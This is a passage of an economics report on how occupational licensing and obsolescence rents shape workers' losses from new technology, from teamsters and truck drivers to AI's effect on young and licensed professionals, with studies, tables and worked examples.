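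Who gains from the new competition also depends on who employs whom. A doctor who owns a practice can hire a nurse practitioner and keep part of the saving. But only 12% of doctors now work alone in their own practice, down from 41% in 1983, and health systems employ 55%. An employed family doctor, like a junior lawyer whose firm buys software, is less likely to make the decision or share in the saving.

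### Tax preparers

Tax preparation software faced almost no legal barrier, so clients could switch to it as soon as it was cheap and good enough. Tens of millions did, but paid preparers still complete roughly half of individual federal returns, decades after the software appeared.

The people who switched to tax software first probably had the simplest affairs, such as one job and no business, since someone with rental income and a divorce has more reason to pay for help. If so, preparers were left with the harder work, as accounting clerks were when computers took over their simpler tasks. But preparers' share of returns does not show what happened to their fees, which cheap software may have held down even for clients who never used it.

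Because almost anyone could become a preparer, competition had probably already removed most of the rent, and preparers had no expensive permit to lose. Those whose clients left still lost the value of their experience, which can matter a great deal to someone near retirement. Some clients kept paying a preparer even though the law did not require it, so licensed accountants and lawyers may also keep some clients even if they lose their legal protection.

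### Teamsters and obsolescence rents

Uber spread too quickly for most taxi drivers to plan for it, but many workers can see a new technology coming. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) models what happens before it arrives. In the model, people choose an occupation when young and may find it hard to leave later. If a new technology might destroy an occupation's pay during their career, fewer young people enter. The shortage raises pay until it makes up for the risk, and the paper calls this extra pay an obsolescence rent.

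Suppose a career has two halves, and a safe job pays $50,000 a year in both. A second job will pay only $20,000 in the second half if a machine arrives by then, and the chance of that is one in two. Young people will take the risky job only if it pays *w* thousand dollars such that

*w* + ½*w* + ½ × 20 = 50 + 50

Pay before the machine arrives is $60,000, which includes an obsolescence rent of $10,000 a year. An entrant averages $60,000 over a career if the machine does not arrive and $40,000 if it does, or $50,000 on average. For young workers, the extra pay therefore compensates for risk and would not count as rent in the usual sense. Older workers do better, because someone who switches into the occupation halfway through a career, once it is clear that the machine will not arrive in time to matter, earns the extra $10,000 a year at no risk. The model predicts fewer workers, higher pay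 and an older workforce before the machine arrives, and a sharp fall in pay afterwards.

Cavounidis and colleagues tested this on teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. By about 1910 it was becoming clear that motor trucks would one day replace them, but bad roads and high costs made it uncertain when. The First World War ended that uncertainty by showing that trucks worked and leaving thousands of surplus ones for sale.

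| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teamsters | 421,983 | 350,657 | 177,815 |
| Registered trucks | about 10,000 | just over 1 million | about 3.5 million (1929) |

The number of teamsters fell by 17% between 1910 and 1920, although trucks had taken over little of their work by then. Men aged 20 in 1910 were about two-thirds as likely to become teamsters over the next decade as men aged 20 in 1900 had been. The oldest men became more likely to enter the occupation. This is the most convincing result, because an ordinary decline would be unlikely to attract older men, even if it discouraged young ones.

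The evidence on pay is weaker. Union pay scales in five cities show teamsters' pay rising 8.1% by 1919 relative to similar trades, then falling 19.8% in a single year. The rise is only marginally significant, and it came during and just after the war, when the army and its suppliers also needed wagons. Cavounidis and colleagues argue that a surge in freight is unlikely to explain it, because rail tonnage was roughly flat in those years apart from a dip in 1919. Local shortages of drivers could still have raised pay.

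Among teamsters who left for other work in the 1920s, 13% of the youngest group became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5% of the oldest. Older men more often became labourers or farmers. The new occupation therefore mainly helped younger men, who had the most working years left.

A similar pattern appears in more recent data. Cavounidis and colleagues followed pay and employment from 2005 to 2019, using Frey and Osborne's ratings of how likely computers were to replace each occupation. Even among occupations that had not yet shrunk much, employment grew about 2% a year more slowly in those rated certain to be replaced than in those rated safe, while weekly earnings grew about 0.2% a year faster. Part of the earnings gap disappears after allowing for workers' age, education and other characteristics, so the obsolescence rent in these jobs was at most small.

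Rising pay is therefore a poor guide to how safe a profession is. If students avoid law because they expect AI to do the work, lawyers' fees could rise for some years, and the bar might credit licensing for the increase. Long training should strengthen the effect, since in the model there is no obsolescence rent when workers can switch jobs freely. Medicine may be an exception because it has more than two applicants for every place, so a fall in applications might not reduce the number of new doctors.

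### Truck drivers and self-driving vehicles

Truck drivers are now in a position like that of teamsters before 1920, except that the law requires them to hold a commercial driver's licence. The licence does not protect them from driverless trucks, so their union has tried to create a new barrier by demanding human operators in autonomous trucks. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, refused, according to *The Teamsters Want To Keep Transportation Costs Higher* (2025), a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

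*End of the Road?* (Salman, 2025) examines whether drivers are already leaving, using licence records from California and New York State and a map of where Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had begun to offer rides. In California, commercial licences as a share of all licences fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point in the areas Waymo served, compared with other areas in the same county. This fall is surprisingly large, since the average share in the state is only 2.8% and driverless taxis do not compete with trucks. However, Waymo chose where to operate, and the same neighbourhoods may have been losing truck drivers for other reasons, such as rising rents.

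Salman's second test avoids part of this problem. New York State had no such service, but some of its residents had more Facebook friends in Phoenix and San Francisco, where Waymo started. In places one standard deviation more connected to those cities, the share of newly issued licences that were for heavy trucks fell by 0.23 percentage points, or 9% of its average, and by 0.41 points among drivers aged 42 or younger. Local bus and delivery drivers, whose work is harder to automate, showed no clear change. Having friends in similar cities without Waymo made no difference.

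The younger drivers' reaction fits the model of obsolescence rents, as do the small increases in hours and earnings that Salman found in national survey data for the drivers who remained. Cavounidis and colleagues found a more mixed pattern among truckers up to 2019. Entry fell sharply among men aged 30 to 45 and rose among older men, but it did not fall among the youngest.

Salman extrapolates the 9% fall in licences issued to a national loss of 180,000 drivers, which is probably too high. New York's data count licences issued in a year, including renewals, and each lasts eight years, so a 9% fall in licences issued would take years to become a 9% fall in drivers. In the national survey, which covers a broader group of drivers and ends in 2021, the same difference in social ties was associated with only 1.2% fewer drivers.

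Drivers may also suffer before anyone loses a job. In households with a driver or factory worker and more friends near Waymo's services, spending on alcohol and tobacco rose by $2.60 a month, or 15%, which Salman interprets as a sign of anxiety. Fear of losing the job could also help cause job losses. If it leads fewer people to train as drivers, wages rise and employers have more reason to use self-driving trucks, much as rents give them reason to automate.

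### How AI differs from these competitors

In the taxi and medical cases, competitors got round the entry barrier without removing it. Uber's drivers worked under a different legal category, and nurse practitioners under a different licence. AI companies can do something similar where the law lets them sell advice as information or self-help. People who had recently paid for protection, such as medallion buyers, lost the most. Taxi drivers who kept driving lost much less on average, and specialist doctors kept their advantage.

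AI can spread faster than a new human occupation. Nurse practitioners took about forty years to win independent practice in 27 states, and each of them still needs years of training. Uber more than tripled the number of self-employed drivers in three years because it needed only people with cars. A company that improves a chatbot can offer the new version to every client in the country the same day. Hospitals and law firms will take longer to change how they work, and signature rules will slow them further, but students must decide whether to begin a seven-year legal education before they know how long the change will take.

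The new competitors also created jobs that displaced workers, or people like them, could take. Some young teamsters learned to drive trucks. Workers who lost jobs elsewhere turned to Uber. Four years after Uber arrived, a recent layoff raised a person's chance of starting to drive for it by an amount equal to 79% of the average entry rate. When software writes a contract, there may be no comparable new jobs, and the savings go to clients and the software's owners.

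AI could also threaten many occupations at once, which would remove the obsolescence rent. In the example, young people demand $60,000 because a safe job pays $50,000. If the other job faces the same risk, the first need not pay more to attract them. Entrants would then bear the risk without being paid for it. Paralegals would be in a better position if they became lawyers' main competitors, as nurse practitioners became family doctors' competitors, but in most states the law would have to change first.

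## Which workers lose when skilled work is automated

Between 1980 and 2016, automation hurt Americans without a college degree most, because machines took over routine jobs that had paid them well. AI affects more skilled work. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine language models rate how far AI could help with the tasks in British jobs, and high-skill occupations ranked 37 percentile points above lower-skilled ones. These rankings don't show who will lose, because the same software might help a law firm's partners and make its graduate recruits unnecessary. Research on earlier inventions found some of the largest losses among older, well-paid workers, while the evidence since 2022 points to losses among people in their early twenties.

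### Losses among people already in work

In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, a working paper revised in November 2025, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) followed individual American workers as new inventions reached their occupations. They used only the most important tenth of patents, those that differed most from earlier patents and most resembled later ones. They had GPT-4, a language model, sort the tasks in official job descriptions into routine and non-routine, then used software to compare the wording of each patent with that of each occupation's tasks. They counted a patent as labour-saving for an occupation if it resembled the routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting, meaning it should make workers more productive, if it resembled the non-routine ones.

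The same patent can count as a tool for one occupation and a substitute for another. A method for copying DNA counts as a tool for biochemists because it resembles their non-routine work, and as a substitute for laboratory technicians because it resembles their routine work.

Kogan and colleagues assigned each patent to the industry of the firm that held it, so an occupation's exposure varied between industries and from year to year. They could therefore compare workers in the same occupation, with similar ages and past earnings, who worked in industries where inventors had been more or less active. The earnings data came from Social Security records for 1981 to 2016 and included about 2.8 million yearly observations on people aged 25 to 55. These records follow people from job to job, so they include the losses of those who left the occupation, which average pay figures miss. The table shows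 the effect of moving from typical exposure to exposure in the top tenth.

| | Labour-saving inventions | Labour-augmenting inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation and industry, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of people already there, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
| The same, by age | Similar at all ages | About zero at 25 to 35, negative for older workers |
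| The same, by pay compared with colleagues | Similar at all levels | About zero below the median, −4.6% for the top 5% |

Labour-saving inventions cost exposed workers about the same percentage of their earnings whatever their age, education or pay. This is consistent with the finding that less educated workers lost most from past automation, because labour-saving patents mainly targeted occupations in the middle of the pay scale, and workers there lost more because they were exposed more often. If the pattern holds for AI, a lawyer whose routine work AI takes over would lose about as large a share of earnings as an insurance clerk did.

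The losses were also uneven across workers. With greater exposure, the chance that a worker would leave their employer and suffer a steep fall in earnings rose by 1.1 percentage points, from about 17%. Workers in this group earned about 60% less over the next five years than before. These few workers account for roughly half of the average loss.

Labour-augmenting inventions, which help workers do their jobs, raised employment and total pay, but people already in the job lost out. Newcomers earned 2.4% to 4.1% more relative to similar incumbents. The losses fell on workers over 35 and on the best paid, and the chance of losing a job rose by 3.8 percentage points for the top 5% of earners. Kogan and colleagues conclude that some of a worker's skill is tied to a particular technology, so people who had mastered the old one had the most to lose. Autor and Thompson cite this research on the falling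 value of older workers' expertise. The pattern applies only to labour-augmenting inventions.

A licence could reduce that loss by limiting how many newcomers with the new skills can enter the occupation. Kogan and colleagues did not separate licensed from unlicensed occupations, so this is a guess. They found that neither kind of invention had much effect on earnings in jobs that depend on dealing with people, including much of teaching and nursing.

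The estimates rely on patents, which show that an invention exists but not that an employer used it. The result for newcomers rests on a small sample, and the loss from labour-augmenting inventions is no longer statistically significant when Kogan and colleagues predict inventions from earlier research in other fields. The comparisons also leave out benefits that a whole industry shares. In a separate estimate, workers in industries with one standard deviation more innovation had 2.5% higher earnings over five years, so some exposed workers may have gained overall.

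The records end before generative AI and cover only people with steady work, so they leave out graduates who never got a first job.

### Young workers since 2022

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up substantially.

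Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It grew by 4% in the most exposed group of occupations, so there is no sign of general job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment between 2022 and June 2026 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, much as it did in the other groups.

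Employers mostly reduced hiring instead of dismissing people. After 2022, hiring in jobs exposed to automation fell behind hiring in other jobs, but the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did elsewhere. Base pay followed much the same path in exposed and other occupations. If young people were avoiding threatened jobs, as they avoided driving wagons after 1910, employers would probably have had to raise starting pay, but there is little sign that they did. However, base pay excludes bonuses, and it may still change because employers adjust wages slowly.

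The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which users mostly hand tasks over to the software from those in which they work on tasks with it. Employment growth among 22 to 25-year-olds was about 10% lower in occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. Working with AI had no such effect on young workers and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also fell most sharply in the states where people use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways.

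Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from books and courses, and complements knowledge they gain from practice. Law fits that description well. Yet their measure puts lawyers and family therapists among the jobs with relatively low exposure to AI, so the 19% gap is weak evidence about either profession.

The researchers describe their findings as early indicators and list three reasons for caution, one of which is education. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds grew about 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When they compared only occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap shrank to 9 points. The same comparison in a sample starting in 2021 gave a gap of 6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nobody knows which figure is right. If something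 other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the estimates that allow for education are closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces what a degree teaches, allowing for education removes part of that effect.

Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to other jobs by mid-2020, when office work continued and much other work stopped. It has since fallen by 30 points. About the first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by the time ChatGPT appeared. The other 17 came later, and the decline continued after interest rates had peaked.

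National surveys also show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial firms (23 and 21 points) but differ for education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs lost 7 points in the ADP data but gained 25 in the survey. Some of that gain comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses. The difference matters for licensed work because schools and hospitals employ most licensed teachers and nurses, although the exposed jobs in a hospital are more often clerical than clinical.

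### Why other studies find less

Other American data support the direction of the result but not always its size or cause. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses tax-based records that cover nearly all private employers. Employment of 22 to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired less, but held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy. Hiring also dropped almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, before most employers could have reorganised their work around it, so cautious hiring after the pandemic boom may explain that first drop better than AI does.

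*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares recent years with earlier recessions. It measures how employment changed in exposed industries relative to others for workers aged 22 to 24, then subtracts the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44. By this measure, young workers' relative loss of employment was about 16% by the end of 2025, compared with 15% in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% in that of 2008–09, both before generative AI chatbots existed. A large relative loss among young workers is therefore not by itself evidence that AI is the cause. In the earlier downturns, however, exposed industries also shed older workers, whereas recently their employment of older workers has held roughly steady.

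A household survey that runs to September 2026 showed a relative loss of about 12%, but giving every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight reduced the estimate to 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A general shortage of hiring would also hurt the young most, because people looking for a first job, unlike those already in work, depend on vacancies. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the labour-oriented American think tank EPI, attributes much of the weak market for new graduates to a low hiring rate across the economy and finds no large losses from AI in high-tech industries. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, whose research Higher Ed Dive reports, also describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy. They attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, leaving most of it to other causes.

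*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) finds that the earnings and hours of Danish workers who used chatbots changed no differently from those of comparable non-users. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots, including lawyers, accountants and teachers, and linked their answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs up to December 2024. Its estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

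Early-career employment also fell in exposed Danish occupations, including the legal professions, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The estimates rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of jobs at those workplaces, which were 43% of the total. Even a fall that large would lower the national share by about 0.14 points, compared with an actual fall of about 0.6 points. By this calculation, employers' adoption of chatbots explains less than a quarter of the decline.

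The Danish and American studies make different comparisons, and both could be right. If every law firm hired fewer graduates, because partners expected AI to do the work soon or because clients now drafted simple contracts themselves, firms with and without chatbots would cut hiring equally. Comparing those firms would show no effect, while comparing law with, say, nursing would show the full drop. Higher interest rates would produce the same two results, so the Danish study cannot distinguish cuts made in anticipation of AI from cuts unrelated to it. It does show that employers had not replaced young staff with the chatbots they provided.

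The Danish comparison may also understate the effect of AI. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, so it compares workplaces with more and less chatbot use. It also ends in 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks alone, and the American gap has continued to widen since then. However, American studies of firms that adopted AI have mixed results. Of those that Meng and Chen cite, one found slower junior hiring, and another found more hiring of entry-level software engineers at firms that adopted an AI coding assistant.

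Remote work is another possible cause, because many jobs exposed to AI are easy to do from home, and employers may hesitate to hire beginners they cannot train in person. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for the fall in early-career hiring in their data from online profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method, as closely as they could, to payroll data and found that AI exposure still mattered.

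British evidence adds to the doubt. Henseke and colleagues used nine language models to rate how exposed occupations were to AI. With every model's ratings, online job advertisements fell in more exposed occupations after 2022. Once they allowed for remote work, the ratings from seven of the nine models gave the opposite result, and the average effect was close to zero. The models ranked jobs in similar orders, but their estimates of the amount of exposure differed even more than these results. The share of British jobs that scored above one half ranged from under 0.1% to 38%.

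The fall in young people's employment in American jobs exposed to AI is well established in some data sources and sectors, but the 19% fall should not all be attributed to AI. Interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain part of it. They are less able to explain why the gap kept widening into 2026, or why it appears mainly where people hand whole tasks to AI.

### Education, pay and sex

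A degree protects workers less than it did in earlier waves of automation, but young workers without one are also at risk. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are graduates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers in jobs exposed to AI did worse than others up to the age of 30, instead of only up to 25. Experience seems to have protected these workers less. Where more than 70% are graduates, employment of young workers fell in both more and less exposed occupations, which suggests that something besides AI was also hurting graduates.

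There is little evidence so far of large changes in pay. In Britain, pay in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure fell about 2% relative to those at the 25th, though the decline began before ChatGPT was released. Since exposure there is concentrated in high-skill work, the decline probably narrowed pay gaps slightly.

Women are more exposed than men because of the occupations they work in. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes monthly updates of the payroll figures, reported these numbers for workers aged 22 to 25 in July 2026:

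| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the most exposed fifth of occupations | 43.8% | 32.4% |
| Yearly change in employment there since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% |
| Yearly change in the least exposed fifth | +1.3% | +2.7% |

Young women did worse than young men in both kinds of occupation, by 2 points a year in those most exposed to AI and 1.4 points in those least exposed. Most of the gap within occupations therefore has little to do with AI. The bigger difference is that many more women than men work in the occupations where young people's employment is shrinking. The ADP sample contains more exposed jobs than the economy as a whole, especially for women, so the national difference is probably smaller.

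### Trainees in licensed professions

Beginners in licensed professions must meet legal requirements as well as persuade an employer to hire them. Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation by the end of 2024, mainly IT support and clerical work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', which is consistent with Autor's hope for wider access to expert work. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such movement into teaching or accountancy, which require years of prior education.

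Newcomers with the right degree still need someone to hire them, and some law firms say they want fewer of them because of AI. LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026) calls MinterEllison the first major Australian firm to admit that AI is reducing its graduate hiring. In Israel, half of the large law firms expect to recruit fewer trainees next March, cutting dozens of posts in total, according to Shafir's *Because of AI* (2026), an article in the business newspaper Globes. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal vacancies have fallen by more than 60% since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors has kept growing.

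These reports are weaker evidence than the payroll data. Vacancies also fell across the British economy in those years, though by less, and a firm short of clients may prefer to blame AI. MinterEllison gave AI as only part of the reason (Neely 2026, *Legal AI raises US$550m as firms cut graduate intakes*). But the number of assistants shrank while the number of solicitors grew, which is what signature rules would produce if software took over the preparation.

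All of these reports concern law. Hospitals may react differently, because federal subsidies and doctors' committees help set the number of American residencies. Software that writes a resident's notes does not directly remove the residency. Junior posts at audit firms have no comparable protection.

A fall in the number of junior jobs does more harm in occupations where a licence requires supervised practice, as it does in American accountancy. New solicitors in England and Wales need two years of qualifying experience, which can include paralegal work, and Israeli lawyers must complete a traineeship. A would-be solicitor cannot qualify until someone provides that experience, whereas a beginner in an unlicensed occupation, such as web development, can learn alone and look for clients.

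AI raises the price of that experience. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trainee's work is worth $70,000 a year to a firm and supervision costs $20,000, and that AI then takes over $40,000 worth of the work at almost no cost.

| | Before AI ($000 a year) | After AI ($000 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the trainee's work | 70 | 30 |
| Cost of supervision | 20 | 20 |
| Most the firm can pay without a loss | 50 | 10 |

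If the law requires two years of training, someone has to cover an extra $80,000. The firm could pay it as an investment, but a newly qualified lawyer can leave for a rival that paid nothing for the training, so each firm would rather hire people trained elsewhere. The trainee could instead accept $10,000 a year where the law allows such low pay, which is easier for those whose well-off parents can help. If neither the firm nor the trainee covers the cost, the post disappears.

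Adding $80,000 to the cost of a licence is equivalent to about $5,000 a year over a 35-year career at 5% interest. In the earlier example of a licensed occupation, a licence cost $20,000 a year, practitioners earned $120,000 and 80,000 people practised. Raising the cost of the licence to $25,000 a year eventually reduces their number to 77,500 and raises pay to $122,500. People who qualified before the change gain $2,500 a year, clients pay more, and new entrants earn $2,500 a year less than before after paying for the licence. If AI also competes with qualified practitioners and holds their pay at $100,000, the higher licence cost reduces the number who practise from 60,000 to 55,000, and incumbents gain nothing.

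AI could also make trainees more valuable, since beginners gained most in the customer service experiment that Autor cites. If a trainee with AI could soon do a second-year lawyer's work, the firm might pay the trainee more. That depends on whether the trainee adds something the software does not and whether a supervisor can check the result quickly.

Hilborne reports that Lord Sales, the Supreme Court judge who predicted a smaller "expert cadre", wants future lawyers to train without AI so that they can supervise it. This remedy would make training more expensive, because a trainee who drafts by hand what software drafts for a few dollars produces almost nothing that clients will pay for. But Neely argues that lawyers learn judgement from the tasks that AI now performs, and this year's graduates will be the senior partners of 2040. A profession that stops training them may save money for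 ten years and then run short of people who can check the software.

### Lost jobs and careers never started

Few of the jobs missing among young people in exposed occupations seem to have been lost through dismissals. Of the 21 missing for every 100 young people in these occupations, 11 reflect an actual fall since 2022 and 10 are growth that did not happen. However, a Californian study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Meng and Chen add that the split between hiring and departures depends on how one counts people who start and leave within the same quarter. Their data also cannot distinguish a graduate's first job from a job change by a young person who is already working.

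Many of the young people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs have probably found other work. Total employment of 22 to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by only 2%, because less exposed occupations hired more of them. The number of young home health aides, for example, has grown. Someone who became an aide instead of an accounts assistant still counts as employed, so employment figures don't measure the difference in pay or prospects.

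For a licensed career, the loss also depends on how much training a person has already paid for. The lawyer in the earlier example earns $160,000, could earn $100,000 in the next best job, and needs $35,000 a year to repay the training. The totals below are for three people who might lose that career at different stages. They assume that the loss lasts until retirement and discount future years at 5%.

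| | Loss each year | Years | Total loss today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who loses the job ten years before retirement | $60,000 | 10 | about $460,000 |
| School leaver who gives up on law before starting | $25,000 | 35 | about $410,000 |
| Law graduate who cannot find a traineeship | $60,000 | 35 | about $980,000 |

The school leaver doesn't pay for the training and so loses less each year than the lawyer, but the losses last much longer. The graduate is worst off, having paid for nearly all of the training without getting the licence needed to earn that money back.

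## Whether licences protect or trap workers when jobs disappear

The losses calculated for the lawyer, the school leaver and the law graduate assume that each can find another job paying $100,000. Licensing affects both whether people lose their jobs and whether they can find another at that pay. A law that stops a hospital from replacing a nurse with a lower-paid worker also stops a redundant office worker from taking a nursing job.

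### Fewer layoffs in recessions

Blair and Chung used a monthly US household survey to compare unemployment among licensed and unlicensed workers before and after the start of the Great Recession and the COVID-19 recession.

| Average unemployment rate | Licensed workers | Unlicensed workers |
|---|---|---|
| Before COVID-19 | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| After it began | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Before the Great Recession | 3.1% | 5.1% |
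| After it began | 5.6% | 9.2% |

Unemployment rose less among licensed workers in the Great Recession and after COVID-19, partly because they were better educated, and better-educated workers were less likely to lose their jobs. Blair and Chung controlled for education, union membership and other characteristics, and left out occupations that every state licenses. They still found that unemployment rose less among licensed workers, by 1.1 percentage points in the Great Recession and 0.8 points after COVID-19, or 27% and 37% of the rise among unlicensed workers. Demand for medical staff in the pandemic does not explain these gaps, because the estimates leave out doctors and nurses.

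The protection came from fewer layoffs, since voluntary departures did not change. During the pandemic it appeared only in states that ordered a lockdown, where employers lost the most business, and it faded after about 16 months. After the Great Recession began, it lasted more than four years. Licensed workers did not give up pay in return, as their earnings advantage stayed the same after COVID-19 and grew by about 1.2 points after the Great Recession.

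The size of the COVID-19 effect is less certain because the estimate relies on people's own reports of whether they needed a licence. Blair and Chung also tried counting everyone in an occupation as licensed if more than half of its workers in that state reported needing a licence. With this measure, the average effect fell to about 0.4 points but remained statistically significant.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Job Loss During Recessions?* (2024), Blair and Chung proposed that licensed workers are safer because the law lets an employer give an unlicensed worker's tasks to a licensed one, but not the reverse. A clinic that loses patients can ask a nurse to answer the telephone, but it cannot ask the receptionist to give injections.

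That does not fully explain why the clinic would keep the nurse, who costs more. The revised version emphasises the difficulty of rehiring. A clinic that expects its patients to return may keep a nurse it does not need this month, because replacing a nurse might take much longer than replacing a receptionist.

The evidence fits the rehiring explanation better. If licensed workers had taken over other people's tasks, unlicensed workers should have lost more jobs in states and industries that employed many licensed people. Blair and Chung found no sign of this, and in the Great Recession unlicensed workers did slightly better in those states and industries. But they compared whole industries, so they could have missed changes within workplaces, such as nurses replacing receptionists in particular clinics.

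Automation removes the reason to keep staff through a slump. An audit firm that expects software to do the checking permanently will not need its juniors back next year, even if they would be hard to replace. Licensing laws also often let software prepare documents that a licensed person then signs.

Protection from layoffs also helps only people who already have a job. So far, American employers seem to have responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people. A law graduate who cannot find a first job gains nothing from a rule that makes qualified lawyers hard to replace.

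### Changing occupation or state

Licensed workers were also 24% less likely than unlicensed workers to change occupation in the following year, and 3% less likely to become unemployed, according to the working-paper version of Kleiner and Xu's *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity*. Someone who has paid for a licence and earns more because of it has good reason to stay, so a low rate of switching does not show that licensed workers are trapped.

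Barriers to entry matter more to people who have lost a job. The version published in 2025 reports that licensing deters people both in and out of work from entering an occupation, but deters those in work more. One likely reason is that they would have to give up a wage to train. Studies of people who move directly between jobs may therefore overstate how far licences shut out the unemployed.

In *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Jackson (2023) matched state rules for 54 low-paid and middle-paid occupations to a survey that recorded the occupations of about 12,000 workers twice, 15 months apart. Without a licence requirement, about 9% of workers changed occupation in that time. A licence requirement reduced the chance of entering an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24%, but had no statistically clear effect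 on leaving one.

Each additional $1,000 in licence fees, in 1999 prices, reduced entry by 1.8 points. Each additional school grade that a state required reduced it by 0.2 points, and each additional year on the minimum age by 0.1 points. The number of exams made no clear difference. Where states charged a fee, the average was $188, which implies a reduction of about 0.3 points. Requiring applicants to have finished high school implies a reduction of about 2 points. These effects overlap because one licence may impose a fee, a schooling requirement and a minimum age.

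The results provide little evidence about graduates who lose their jobs. A 40-year-old with a degree already meets the age and schooling rules, so the remaining barrier is training time, which Jackson did not include. The data also exclude occupations with above-average pay, such as registered nursing.

Workers who lose their jobs can also recover by doing the same work in another state. *How Much of a Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, by Blair and Chung, reports Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner's finding that state-specific licences reduced workers' moves between states by 36%, while national licences did not reduce them. This suggests that having to requalify deters people from moving, and some states now recognise licences from elsewhere to make moving easier.

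Moving to another state helps workers less when they lose jobs to AI than when a factory closes, because software reaches every state at once. It could still help where state laws on AI differ. A therapist who lost clients to a chatbot in Utah might find more work in Illinois, which bars AI therapy, but would need permission to practise there.

### When similar jobs face the same technology

Workers usually move most easily to jobs that need the skills they already have. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) finds that those jobs tend to be exposed to the same technology. Fan's example is a data analyst whose work AI can do. The analyst could easily become a financial analyst or a market researcher, but AI can do much of that work too.

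Fan used official job descriptions to score 306 occupations on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, then used ChatGPT to classify which of 19,200 tasks AI could do without a person. By this measure, AI could do 86% of an economist's tasks but only 8% of a licensed practical nurse's. The most exposed occupations clustered among those that rely heavily on cognitive skills, while older kinds of automation clustered in manual work.

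To find out how readily people move, Fan used changes in pay and employment in the United States between 1980 and 2000, when automation was reducing demand for some occupations. When employers need fewer people in an occupation, either some workers leave or pay falls. In Fan's model the share of the shock that falls on pay is

1.34 / (1.34 + λ)

The 1.34, taken from earlier research, measures how readily employers switch between occupations when relative pay changes. λ measures how readily workers leave the affected jobs for better-paid ones. Fan illustrates the model with two similar office jobs and two similar manual jobs. Putting the estimated values into that example gives these results:

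| What the technology affects | λ | Share of the shock that falls on pay |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two office jobs | 4.8 | 22% |
| One of the two manual jobs | 2.1 | 39% |
| Both office jobs, but neither manual job | 1.1 | 55% |
| Any job, if people could move equally easily between all of them | 3.1 | 30% |

If demand for analysts falls, an analyst can move to the other office job, which limits the fall in pay. If demand falls for both jobs, the analyst has to learn a different kind of work. Real occupations mix several skills, so Fan's estimates for individual occupations range from about 20% to 50%.

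Fan also estimated how much of their lost pay workers recover by changing occupations. Where AI cut an occupation's pay by about a third, people who had worked in it recovered 27% of the loss on average. For example, if an analyst's pay fell from $80,000 to about $54,000, the chance to change jobs would restore about $6,000. Workers who suffered a similar loss from older automation recovered only 20%. The usual assumption that people can move equally easily between all occupations gives 30%, so the clustering of AI exposure makes only a small difference.

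The estimates assume that AI affects pay as strongly as older automation did at the same level of exposure. The speed of automation would also matter. Changes in employment absorbed about two-thirds of automation's effect on demand after 1985, but at first they absorb less than a third in Fan's scenario, where AI reaches the same scale by 2030.

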